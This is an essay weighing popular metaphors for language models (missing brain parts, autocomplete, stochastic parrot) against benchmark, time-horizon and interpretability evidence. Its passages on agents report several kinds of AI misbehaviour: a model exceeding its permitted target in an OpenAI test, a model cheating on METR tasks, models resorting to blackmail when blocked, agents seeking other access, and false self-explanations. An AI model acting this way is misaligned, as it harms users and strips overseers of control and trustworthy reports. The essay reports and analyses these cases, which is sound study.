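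The research on self-explanation matters more once a model can act. A supervisor who wants to know why an agent deleted a file will probably start by asking it or by reading its visible reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but false, like the split-brain patient's story about the chicken shed, the supervisor may fix the wrong thing and let the agent carry on.

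## The language model as a brain with a part missing

The split-brain patients still had all the usual parts of a brain, but several other comparisons say a language model has one working part and lacks another. In different versions, the missing part is slow and deliberate thinking, the brain networks that do the thinking behind speech, or the prefrontal cortex. People who make these comparisons usually also say what developers would have to add, which makes their predictions easier to test than most.

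### Fast thinking without slow thinking

Most people know at once that 2 + 2 is 4, but have to stop and work out 17 × 24. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called quick, automatic thinking System 1 and slow, effortful thinking System 2. The book made the names famous, but *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking* traces the distinction back to antiquity.

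In *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning*, a talk at the AI conference NeurIPS, the computer scientist Bengio (2019) assigned the neural networks of the day to System 1 and future ones to System 2. Bengio was mostly thinking of perception, such as recognising what is in a photograph. The slides describe System 1 as "non-linguistic" and put language under System 2, so a program that writes essays would have been an odd example of System 1.

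Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, applied the idea to language models in an introductory lecture in 2023. He said that they had only a System 1, because they produce one word after another and spend roughly the same time on each. He hoped that people would one day be able to give a model half an hour to think and get a more accurate answer, which was not possible with any model at the time. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the same argument. In an interview quoted in Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models*, he called the fixed amount of computation behind each token "clearly System 1". In Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, LeCun pointed out that people think for longer about harder questions.

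The premise was correct, and for a standard language model it still is. But a model can still spend longer on a hard question by writing more text before it answers. A model that answers with a single token runs through its network once, but if it first writes 500 tokens of visible reasoning, it runs through the network 501 times. The models of 2023 mostly lacked training in how to use the extra text well.

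### Are there two systems at all?

Some psychologists don't think System 1 and System 2 are distinct systems. In their 2018 paper "The mythical number two", David Melnikoff and John Bargh objected that the features people assign to each system don't reliably occur together. System 1 is supposed to be efficient, unintentional, uncontrollable and unconscious. An experienced driver, however, steers with very little effort but still intends to turn left and can decide not to.

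Two defenders of dual-process theories, Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich, had already accepted in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* that such criticisms had force against some of these theories, though not against their own. In their theory, a fast process supplies a default answer, which stands unless slower reasoning intervenes. In *The Insidious Number Two*, Pennycook (2018) replied that Melnikoff and Bargh were attacking claims that current theorists had rejected.

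The objection is even stronger when applied to language models. A model produces each word quickly and with constant effort, like System 1, but its output is language and it can follow an algorithm step by step, like System 2. Nobody knows whether any of this is conscious. If a machine can so easily have some of a system's features without the others, knowing that a model has one of them is little reason to expect the rest.

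*System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* offers an account that suits language models better. System 2 may be the same kind of processing as System 1, with somewhere added to hold intermediate results. Visible reasoning works in much this way, because the same network runs repeatedly and takes its earlier output as input. On this account, the models of 2023 were missing a place to write intermediate results and some training in using it.

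### Language without thought

A second version of the comparison has better evidence from the brain. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes formal from functional linguistic competence. Formal competence is knowing the rules and regularities of a language, for example that "keys" takes "are" in "The keys to the old, wooden kitchen cabinet are on the table". Functional competence is the ability to use language in the world, which also requires reasoning, knowing facts, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people.

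Different networks in the human brain support language and thought. People with global aphasia, usually after a stroke, lose nearly all their language, yet some of them can still play chess, do arithmetic and reason about cause and effect. People with semantic dementia have roughly the opposite problem. They can still speak, but they may no longer know that pumpkins are usually orange, even when tested with pictures. In brain scans of healthy people, the language areas respond when they read or hear sentences, but not when they do sums, solve logic problems or read computer code.

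*The language network as a natural kind within the broader landscape* (Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev, 2024) reviews the evidence for this language network, which lies mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes. In a 2025 Quanta Magazine interview, *The Polyglot Neuroscientist Resolving How the Brain Parses Language*, Evelina Fedorenko described it as a fairly shallow system that handles eight to ten words at a time. It responds as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sentence that makes sense. Asked whether everyone has something like a language model in their head, she replied "Pretty much", and specified *early* language models.

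The human language network passes its results to other networks, which hold the meanings and do the thinking. A language model on its own has no such networks, so any reasoning it does must happen in the same network that produces the words.

Mahowald and colleagues thought that predicting the next word was enough to teach formal competence but not necessarily functional competence. The models of the time fitted this view well. One model, trained on about as many words as a child hears, scored 86% on a grammar test where people score 89%. But much larger models could still write "Arthur doesn't own a dog. The dog is brown."

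Mahowald and colleagues also warned against assuming that whoever speaks well must think well, an assumption people have made about chatbots since the 1960s. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and decide that a fluent machine cannot think. They avoided this by writing that functional competence was not out of reach for models trained on language, since so much human knowledge is written down.

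They did predict that models which use language as people do would need separate mechanisms for the two abilities. Developers might build these mechanisms in, or the mechanisms might emerge in training. The second possibility makes the prediction hard to test, because a single network might contain separate mechanisms that nobody planned. Researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, found that a model produced gibberish when they disabled the units most involved in language, and they compared this to a stroke. Aphasia patients are so informative because their other abilities survive, but the researchers did not test whether the model's did.

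*The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) also objects that language and thought need not have developed separately, even if they use different parts of an adult brain. Mahowald and colleagues mention evidence for this themselves. Children who get access to language late are also late in learning to reason about other people. Perhaps a system can learn to think partly by learning to talk, and end up with two abilities that look independent.

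### Broca's area and the prefrontal cortex

LeCun gave a simpler version of the argument on the Big Technology Podcast in March 2025, using Broca's area, a small region at the front of the left hemisphere. "That's our LLM," LeCun said, adding that real thinking takes place elsewhere, in mental models of a situation. This anatomy is out of date. Fedorenko told Quanta that Broca's area plans the movements of speech and is just as active when someone talks nonsense. According to The Psychologist, only 2% of 159 experts in one survey thought the classic model of language in the brain, known for Broca's area, was the best available. LeCun's argument still holds if we replace Broca's area with the language network.

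In the popular version of this metaphor, a language model has no prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead that people associate with planning and self-control. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Patel, Karpathy suggested that models might now have this part. Karpathy compared the transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models, to a piece of cortical tissue, and said visible reasoning was "kind of like the prefrontal cortex". Karpathy considered the hippocampus, which helps form memories, and the amygdala, which Karpathy associated with emotions and instincts, to be still missing, and thought developers could perhaps skip the cerebellum.

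Karpathy called these analogies imperfect and said that developers were building something more like ghosts than animals, because the models learn by imitating what people have written. A list of brain parts helps keep track of what a model can't do, but checking the prefrontal cortex off the list doesn't mean that developers have built one.

### How alike are the neurons?

An artificial neuron does a simple calculation. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed rule, such as "pass on the total, or zero if the total is negative". With inputs of 2 and 3 and weights of 0.5 and −0.2, the total is 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the neuron passes on 0.4. A biological neuron is a living cell that sends brief electrical pulses whose timing can matter. It also responds to many chemicals, and its connections keep changing throughout life.

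The layers of a brain and a language model are also arranged differently. In *Adam Marblestone*, another of Patel's interviews, Marblestone explains that the six layers of the cortex are layers of tissue at one spot, and that connections from one brain area to the next are closer to what engineers mean by layers. A brain also keeps learning, while a language model normally starts every conversation with the same weights. A brain is also very cheap to run. ARC Prize, a foundation that publishes puzzles for testing AI, estimates that a person's brain uses about 0.6 cents' worth of electricity in a 90-minute session.

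Yet language models do resemble the brain at a larger scale. Mahowald and colleagues describe studies in which researchers used a language model's internal activity to predict how the brain's language network would respond to new sentences. Evidently, two systems built from very different units can represent sentences in similar ways. This supports comparing a model's abilities with those of a brain network, but not inferring what a model can do from what a brain cell can do.

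### Longer thought and unfamiliar puzzles

If a language model has only fast thinking or only language, it should write fluently but reason badly, and more time shouldn't help. It should also fail on unfamiliar puzzles. In slides from 2021, Bengio observed that machine learning did poorly on cases unlike its training data, and that people use System 2 for those cases.

The first two predictions fitted the models of 2023 but failed soon afterwards. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which was not designed with separate parts for language and reasoning, learned to check its work without being shown how. It became far better at reasoning as its visible reasoning grew longer.

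The best-known test of the third prediction is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that are easy for people and hard for machines. In the first two versions, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize hides the puzzles it uses for official scores, to make memorised answers less likely. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), at least two members of the public with no special training solved each puzzle in the second version, ARC-AGI-2.

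In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on their benchmark. Since o3 already used visible reasoning, this was good evidence for LeCun's claim two months earlier that such reasoning was "very limited". By December, ARC Prize reported 37.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with up to 64,000 reasoning tokens, and 24% for the best entry in a public competition with much cheaper systems. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

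ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. Frontier models scored under 1% at launch. Later scores depend heavily on the software around the model, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the "provider adapter" setup, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, and the software condenses long conversations.

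| Model, 2026 | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 79% | 97.7% |

The standard scores for the two November models come from Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletters of that month, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. ARC Prize lists Fable's 97.7% without naming the setup, which was presumably the adapter.

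More reasoning helped GPT-6 Astra in the standard setup, but unevenly. It scored 35.2% with its reasoning setting at "none", 17.5% at "low" and 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, it scored 96.7% even at "none", so keeping its earlier work evidently mattered more than thinking longer at each step. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* also attributes the older model's 7.8% to the test software, which discarded its reasoning after every action. Some of what looked like a missing ability in the model was therefore caused by the software around it. ARC Prize still reports the standard score because, it reasonably argues, a truly general AI should be able to manage with its own notes.

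With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra also learned the games quickly, needing fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. In another setup, where it could run code, it wrote small programs that modelled a maze and its moving guards, and it checked the programs' predictions against what happened. These programs are close to LeCun's own definition of a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an imagined action.

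So the prediction about unfamiliar puzzles has failed for the strongest models of late 2026, which had also begun to prove new theorems. It still holds for some others, such as Meta's Muse Spark Open, from October 2026, which scored 89% on the first version of ARC-AGI but 0.42% on the third. ARC Prize points out that its games are small and follow fixed rules, unlike most of the real world.

### Did added reasoning refute the comparison?

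Karpathy and Bengio both used the comparison to describe what still had to be built, and developers have since built the main part of it. Karpathy said in 2023 that language models had only a System 1 so far, and described how they might get a System 2. The Go program AlphaGo had first imitated human players and then improved by playing for wins. Karpathy thought language models could do something similar in narrow fields where a computer can score the answers, and that is roughly how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. Bengio's abstract, which NeurIPS published in 2019, had already named two tools for reaching System 2: attention, the central mechanism of the transformer, and reinforcement learning, which is training by reward.

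LeCun made a stronger claim on the podcast, saying that language models could not solve new problems and that scaling them up would never produce human-level AI. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that a "pure LLM" doesn't search for solutions, and that systems which generate many answers and use a separate network to choose the best are no longer pure. If every model that succeeds stops counting as a language model, the claim becomes too vague to test. Taken literally, the claim does poorly, because R1-Zero needs no separate network to choose its answer.

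In *AI for the Real World*, Gamble reports a better reply from LeCun. He argues that language models do well at mathematics and programming because reasoning in those fields is largely symbol manipulation, and that this success won't carry over to everyday tasks that need common sense. The ARC games don't settle whether he is right, because they too are made of simple symbols on a grid.

The comparison was right about what models did badly, but it misled people about the remedy. Much of the improvement came from training the existing network differently and letting it keep notes, whereas "a missing part" suggests something engineers would have to invent and attach.

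### Safe until someone adds the part

The comparison can be reassuring. If a machine must be able to plan to be dangerous, and language models can't plan, then they aren't dangerous. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024, LeCun said that language models "certainly can't plan". He saw a bigger danger in a few companies controlling AI. In 2026, French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reported that LeCun mocked both the belief that language models lead to superintelligence and the people who worry about AI safety.

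But LeCun has also drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from the same missing part. He told Gamble that it was hard to understand how anyone could think of building agents that can't predict the consequences of their actions. Brown University (2026) reports a talk in which he presented world models as crucial for systems that take safe and meaningful actions. Being unable to plan is fairly harmless in a chatbot, but it may lead an agent to delete a folder without foreseeing that other programs need it. The popular version suggests the same danger, because a person without a working prefrontal cortex may act on impulse.

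Adding the missing part should make that kind of accident rarer. It also makes an agent better at reaching any goal it pursues, including one that nobody intended, and we can't tell from the comparison what that goal would be. An agent gets its goals from its instructions and training, so it can delete files without anger or greed. Some people may still find comfort in Karpathy's missing amygdala, because a machine without emotions can't feel either one.

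Anyone who relied on the part being missing to keep models safe needed to notice when models gained it, and there was no single moment when they did. On the same standard setup, the ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in less than two months. In another setup, where GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, the software preserved reasoning that the testers at ARC Prize could not see.

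## The language model as autocomplete

As someone types, a phone keyboard suggests words that are likely to come next. People who call a language model "glorified autocomplete" mean that it does the same thing on a larger scale. The brain comparisons credit the model with part of a mind, but this one makes it seem harmless, because people don't worry about what a keyboard feature might do.

### Who said it, and what is true in it

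The phrase became common after ChatGPT appeared. In 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus said that language models were "just trying to autocomplete our sentences", and that making them bigger would not make them truthful or reliable, because they had no models of the world. The blog post *GPT3 is Just Spicy Autocomplete* (2023) recommended an interview with Marcus. The blogger said that the claim applied only to 2023 and that language models might still lead to something more general.

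Later versions dropped the date. In June 2025, Tyler Austin Harper wrote in The Atlantic that language models don't think but make "statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another". The journalist Kelsey Piper replied in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) that such claims are "highbrow misinformation", the philosopher Joseph Heath's term for statements that are rarely literally false but mislead educated readers.

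The comparison is partly right, because every language model, from GPT-2 in 2019 to the strongest agents of late 2026, writes by predicting one token at a time. One of Piper's readers insisted on this point, commenting that later training only shifts the distribution of predictions.

On a phone, the person typing decides whether to accept each suggestion, while a chatbot's software accepts a suggestion automatically and goes on to the next.

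### From the training to the machine

People rarely spell out the argument behind the phrase, but it seems to go like this:

1. Developers trained the model only to predict the next word.
2. So predicting the next word is all it does.
3. So it cannot plan, cannot go beyond its training text and cannot have goals.

The premise about training is true of GPT-2, which Piper installed on a laptop to see what a pure text predictor does. Given "who was the president in 1880", the model continued with invented details about a president who resigned and then won a seat in Congress. When Piper added "answer in iambic pentameter", it produced a passage about a Mrs. Taylor and some old letters, because it treated the instruction as more text to continue.

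The models people use today have also gone through post-training, which changes what makes a word probable. When developers train by reward, the model writes a whole answer, a program or a person scores it, and the algorithm raises the probability of the words in answers that scored well. On a web page, another exercise might well follow "What is 17 × 24?", but if only answers containing 408 earn a reward, the model will learn to answer 408.

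Piper and the reader were both partly right. The model still outputs a table of probabilities, as the reader said, so "predicting the next word" describes the format of its output. But after post-training, those probabilities no longer estimate how a typical document would continue.

Even a pure text predictor may do more internally than predict text. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) argues that assuming it only predicts confuses the process that shaped a system with what the system does. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but someone solving an equation isn't thinking about either, and a monk can take a vow of celibacy. Alexander adds that, according to a leading theory in neuroscience, brains also learn largely by predicting their next sensory inputs.

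Alexander's best evidence is a study of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. A line break is a token, so this is next-token prediction. Researchers at Anthropic found that the model tracks its position in the line with numbers that trace spirals in a six-dimensional space, and rotates these spirals to make comparisons. Nobody designed this method, which developed because training rewarded correct predictions and keeping count helped the model make them.

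Alexander also writes that, at a higher level, a model's reasoning looks like "good, normal thinking". This is less certain, since Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, adds 36 and 59 by a two-path method that most people wouldn't use. The evolution analogy shows that we can't infer a system's inner workings from its training objective, whether we expect to find human thought or nothing.

### The rabbit at the end of the line

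If a language model only ever looks for the next word, it should write rhyming verse by improvising until the end of a line and then looking for a rhyme. The Anthropic researchers who studied Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition expected to find this. They gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers used their simplified copy of the network to see what was active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They found features (the parts of the copy that people can label) for "rabbit" and "habit", both of which rhyme with "grab it". The "rabbit" feature contributed to the second line's last word and to earlier words such as "like", which helped build a sentence that could end with "rabbit".

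The researchers then changed the corresponding activity in the original model at the line break. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". When they put in "green" instead, it wrote a line that no longer rhymed but led sensibly to "green". So the planned word influenced the words the model wrote before it.

This method has serious limits. The simplified copy leaves out some of what the original network does, and the researchers said it gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the copy may have missed the plan. The plans they did find were also very short, reaching only to the end of one line.

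Still, one good case refutes the claim that a next-word predictor *cannot* plan. Training on prediction would also plausibly produce some planning. A poet who wrote "like" often already had a particular rhyme in mind, so a model that works out how the line will end will predict "like" more accurately.

### Beyond the training text

A small experiment from 2023 shows that transformers can go beyond their data in one sense, by doing more than repeating or rearranging what they have read. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a tiny transformer to add numbers on a sort of clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 makes 7. At first it memorised the sums in its training set and failed on the others. After much more training, it suddenly began to get nearly all the others right. The researchers looked inside and found that it had learned to turn numbers into angles and add them by rotating around a circle,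 a method that works for any sum on the clock.

That network was not trained on language, but a real language model provides similar evidence. In 2022, Aitor Lewkowycz and colleagues at Google gave a language model extra training on technical text, after which it solved about half the problems in a difficult mathematics set. They searched the training text for the 100 problems it did best on and found none of them. They also changed the wording and the numbers in some problems, and the model did no worse.

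The claim could also mean that a model can't be cleverer than the people who wrote its training text. Marcus wrote in a 2023 paper, quoted in The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*, that models work on "fossilized" human language, which makes it sound as if they could never produce anything new. But *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* explains that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it, so the writer's ability sets no upper limit on the predictor's. A doctor who writes that a bat farmer came in with a cough and then developed a fever only has to record what happened. To predict the word "fever" before reading it, a system needs some idea of the disease.

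This shows only that there is no ceiling in principle. How far a model actually gets is an empirical question, and by September 2026 strong evidence had refuted the prediction that language models can't go beyond their data. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, whose solutions could not have been in any training text.

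### LeCun's compounding errors

In talks from 2023 onwards, Yann LeCun expressed the case against next-word prediction as a formula. It assumes that each new word has a chance *e* of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, independently of the other words. An answer of *n* words is right only if none of them does this, so the probability of a right answer is (1 − *e*)^*n*. If *e* is 0.01 and the answer is 1,000 words long, that probability is about 1 in 23,000. LeCun concluded that this could not be fixed without a major redesign.

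The arithmetic is correct. But a model that answers one word at a time can also correct itself one word at a time, by writing something like "wait, that's wrong" and going back. A mistake that the model repairs is not irrecoverable, so it shouldn't count towards *e*. Suppose that the model makes a mistake on 1% of words but notices and repairs some share of these mistakes:

| Share of mistakes repaired | Irrecoverable mistakes per word | Chance that 1,000 words end up right |
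|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.00004 |
| 90% | 0.001 | 0.37 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.90 |
| 99.9% | 0.00001 | 0.99 |

Every row uses the same formula, and its value still shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. Whether that matters for an answer of a given length depends on how well the model repairs its errors, which has to be measured.

The other assumptions are doubtful too. Words don't all carry the same risk. After "the United States of", for example, there is hardly any way to go wrong. If only ten words in an answer involve a real decision, and each has a 1% chance of ruining the answer, the answer will be right about 90% of the time (0.99^10). The chances aren't independent either, because the model uses the words it has already written to choose the next one. This can make a wrong answer more likely than LeCun's formula suggests, because the model may build on its own mistake,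 or less likely, if the mistake is obvious enough for the model to catch.

In 2023 LeCun had a point, because GPT-4 was bad at reviewing its own answers, but later models such as R1-Zero learned to do it. An agent also gets help from outside. When a video game that Claude was modifying crashed while Piper was playing it, Piper told Claude there was a screenshot of the error message on the desktop. Claude found the screenshot, read it and changed the code, and the game worked the next time Piper played.

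### How long a task can a model finish?

If errors compounded as LeCun feared, language models would be unable to complete long tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task they can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. METR timed human experts on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI agents. A model's 50% time horizon is the time human experts need for tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time.

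METR finds a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to its successes and failures. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*), where *h* is the time horizon and *k* sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. If *k* were 1, a model with a horizon of 12 hours would succeed on 80% of 3-hour tasks, since 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8.

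METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how difficult a task is, and that an agent usually finishes in a fraction of the human time. The human standard is a skilled person who is new to the project, such as a freelancer. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because the parts of a long task must be connected, as when each repair to a complicated program reveals a new fault.

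| Model | Published | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | about 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 it was doubling about every 3.6 months, citing The Information for this figure and the one about GPT-6 Astra. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) admitted that by March this already looked much too low.

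*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. LeCun's argument leaves these factors out. METR's repeated runs are also evidence against it. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If the failures came from random errors that accumulate, the results should vary much more between runs. Some tasks seem to have been beyond the model's ability, and others well within it.

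The exact horizons are much less certain than the trend. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks in the suite took people 16 hours or more, which left almost no tasks long enough to test the best models. METR couldn't produce a robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because of cheating. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler varied the assumptions about human working times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could put the horizons off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

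Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases in length.

A bigger problem with applying these figures to ordinary work is that METR's original tasks have clear instructions and results that a computer can check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's November 2026 update, which added tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new evaluations for METR to use. METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse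 than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Tests on real work support the same conclusion. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research organisation Epoch AI gave some of its own work to six models, including the two in the title, and none met the standard it expects of its employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of real research tasks that models can complete 80% of the time. The estimates were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Those based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

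Language models' strengths and weaknesses don't fit the autocomplete view very well. The web is full of arguments about philosophy and opinions about what makes a good test, so a pure text predictor should do well on these topics and struggle with a week of debugging. Models' strengths instead follow the rewards in post-training. Developers can reward a model for a program that runs or a sum that comes out right, but rewarding a good choice of research question is much harder, because nobody may know for years whether it was good.

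### No wants, no danger?

People often use the autocomplete comparison to reassure. The reasoning is that autocomplete can't want anything, so it is dangerous only if a person misuses it or believes something false that it says. Piper observes that the comparison, if true, would be a reason to dismiss warnings that AI systems might act against human interests. But *GPT3 is Just Spicy Autocomplete*, an early use of the phrase, called text generators an existential threat to democracy, because people could use them to produce targeted misinformation.

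There is a serious argument for this. In next-token training, the documents already exist, and nothing the model outputs can change what the next word was. The training therefore favours outputs only for their accuracy, never for their effect on the world. A model trained this way will continue an arsonist's diary as readily as a fire-safety manual. A human enemy is dangerous largely because they keep trying when one approach fails. Nothing in next-token training seems to produce that kind of persistence, and a model confined to a chat window couldn't act on it anyway.

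The autocomplete metaphor is about right for GPT-2 on Piper's laptop, but it fails for an agent in two ways. First, post-training does favour outputs for their effects, since a coding agent may get its reward when the program finally runs. An agent trained this way will try another approach when one fails, which is the persistence that autocomplete is supposed to lack. Second, an agent has tools. Suppose an agent is trying to fix some failing tests, and the most probable next command is one that deletes the folder containing them. The software carries out the command and the owner loses the folder, whether the command came from malice, a misunderstanding or a table of probabilities.

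Another of Piper's readers, who thought the article exaggerated what Claude could do, asked whether anyone would give Claude a credit card and let it book their flights. Most people would hesitate because Claude might make a mistake, not because they suspect it of having motives of its own.

Whether the model has goals depends on what people mean by "goal". The meaning that matters most for safety is a result that a system keeps working towards when something gets in its way. Agents have goals in this sense, so the prediction that models have none has failed for them. If a goal requires feeling a desire, the prediction is too vague to judge, because nobody knows how to test whether a model feels one.

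OpenAI tested whether its models, when given a difficult or impossible task, go beyond the target they have permission to work on. Without the safeguards used in the released product, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Both models produce their output one token at a time, so both are autocomplete in the only sense in which any language model is. Knowing only that would not have helped anyone predict which model would stay within its limits.

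The argument about effects shows that a system without wants can do damage, but not how much damage or how hard it would be to stop. An agent that deletes a folder by mistake will do no more harm once someone takes away its access, but an agent pursuing a result may look for another way to get access. In some tests, models have resorted to blackmail. To tell these cases apart, we have to watch what an agent does after someone blocks it.

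## The language model as a stochastic parrot

People who call a language model a "stochastic parrot" mean that it has learned which words go together but not what they mean, much as a parrot can learn to say "good morning" without learning what the phrase is for. "Stochastic" means involving chance. The phrase comes from a 2021 paper about the risks of large language models. The argument behind it dates from 2020 and uses a thought experiment about an octopus.

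### The octopus on the cable

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguist Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller imagined two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is extremely good at statistics and eventually learns to predict how B will reply to almost anything. Then it gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

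Bender and Koller imagined an octopus that intercepts messages between two people, A and B, learns their patterns, and starts answering A in B's place. The octopus does well at small talk. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for B's opinion, it can get away with "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say things like that and A will read meaning into the reply. Later, A is chased by a bear, grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller thought the octopus would have nothing useful to say, because it has never connected the word "stick" with a stick.

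The story depends on a distinction between form and meaning. Form is the part of language that anyone can observe, such as sounds, marks on paper or bytes in a file. Meaning is the relation between those forms and something outside language, usually what the speaker is trying to communicate. Bender and Koller argued that a system given only forms cannot learn that relation, however many it is given. They allowed that a system might learn some meaning if the text came with information about something outside language, such as pictures.

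### A paper and a dispute

Bender wrote the next paper with Angelina McMillan-Major, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. Gebru and Mitchell co-led Google's AI ethics team. In late 2020, Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. Gebru wrote that she would plan to leave unless Google explained why. On December 2, Google told her it accepted her resignation, but Gebru said the company had fired her. Google dismissed Mitchell the following February. The published paper lists Mitchell as "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

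Bender's list of press coverage of *Stochastic Parrots* starts with articles from that December, three months before the authors presented the paper at a conference. Many people therefore probably knew the paper as the cause of a scandal before they knew what it argued.

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) define a language model as a system that strings together pieces of language from its training data. On their definition, it does this "haphazardly", using statistics about which pieces tend to go together but taking no account of what they mean.

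They argue that a language model isn't trying to communicate anything, and that it writes without "any model of the world" or any picture of what its reader knows or thinks. People find the text coherent because they interpret it the way they interpret what other people write. When we read a letter from a stranger, we form a rough picture of who wrote it and what they meant, and we do the same with a model's output even though nobody meant anything by it.

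### Most of the dangers don't need a parrot

The definition takes up one sentence of a fourteen-page paper, and most of the rest is about harm. Some of the dangers would exist whether or not the model understood anything:

| Danger | An example from the paper | Does it depend on the model not understanding? |
|---|---|---|
| Pollution and cost | Training one model, including an automated search for its design, emitted an estimated 284 tonnes of CO₂. An average person is responsible for 5 tonnes a year. | No |
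| Bias and abuse | Models learn stereotypes and slurs from the web and repeat them. | No |
| Leaks of personal data | Researchers extracted personal information from a model's training text. | No |
| Deliberate misuse | GPT-3 could write as a conspiracy theorist, which would help extremists to recruit. | No |
| Misplaced trust | Facebook translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. | Partly |
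| Wasted research | Researchers work on beating language tests instead of on language understanding. | Yes |

Deliberate misuse gets worse if the model understands more than a parrot does, because a recruiter who understands the recruit is more persuasive. Bias doesn't require a lack of understanding either, since people who understand language are biased too.

The worry about wasted research does depend on the metaphor, and it has held up worst. Bender and colleagues doubted that the effort going into large models would bring general language understanding any closer. If tests can detect such understanding, the effort has brought it much closer, and if they can't, there is no way to test the doubt.

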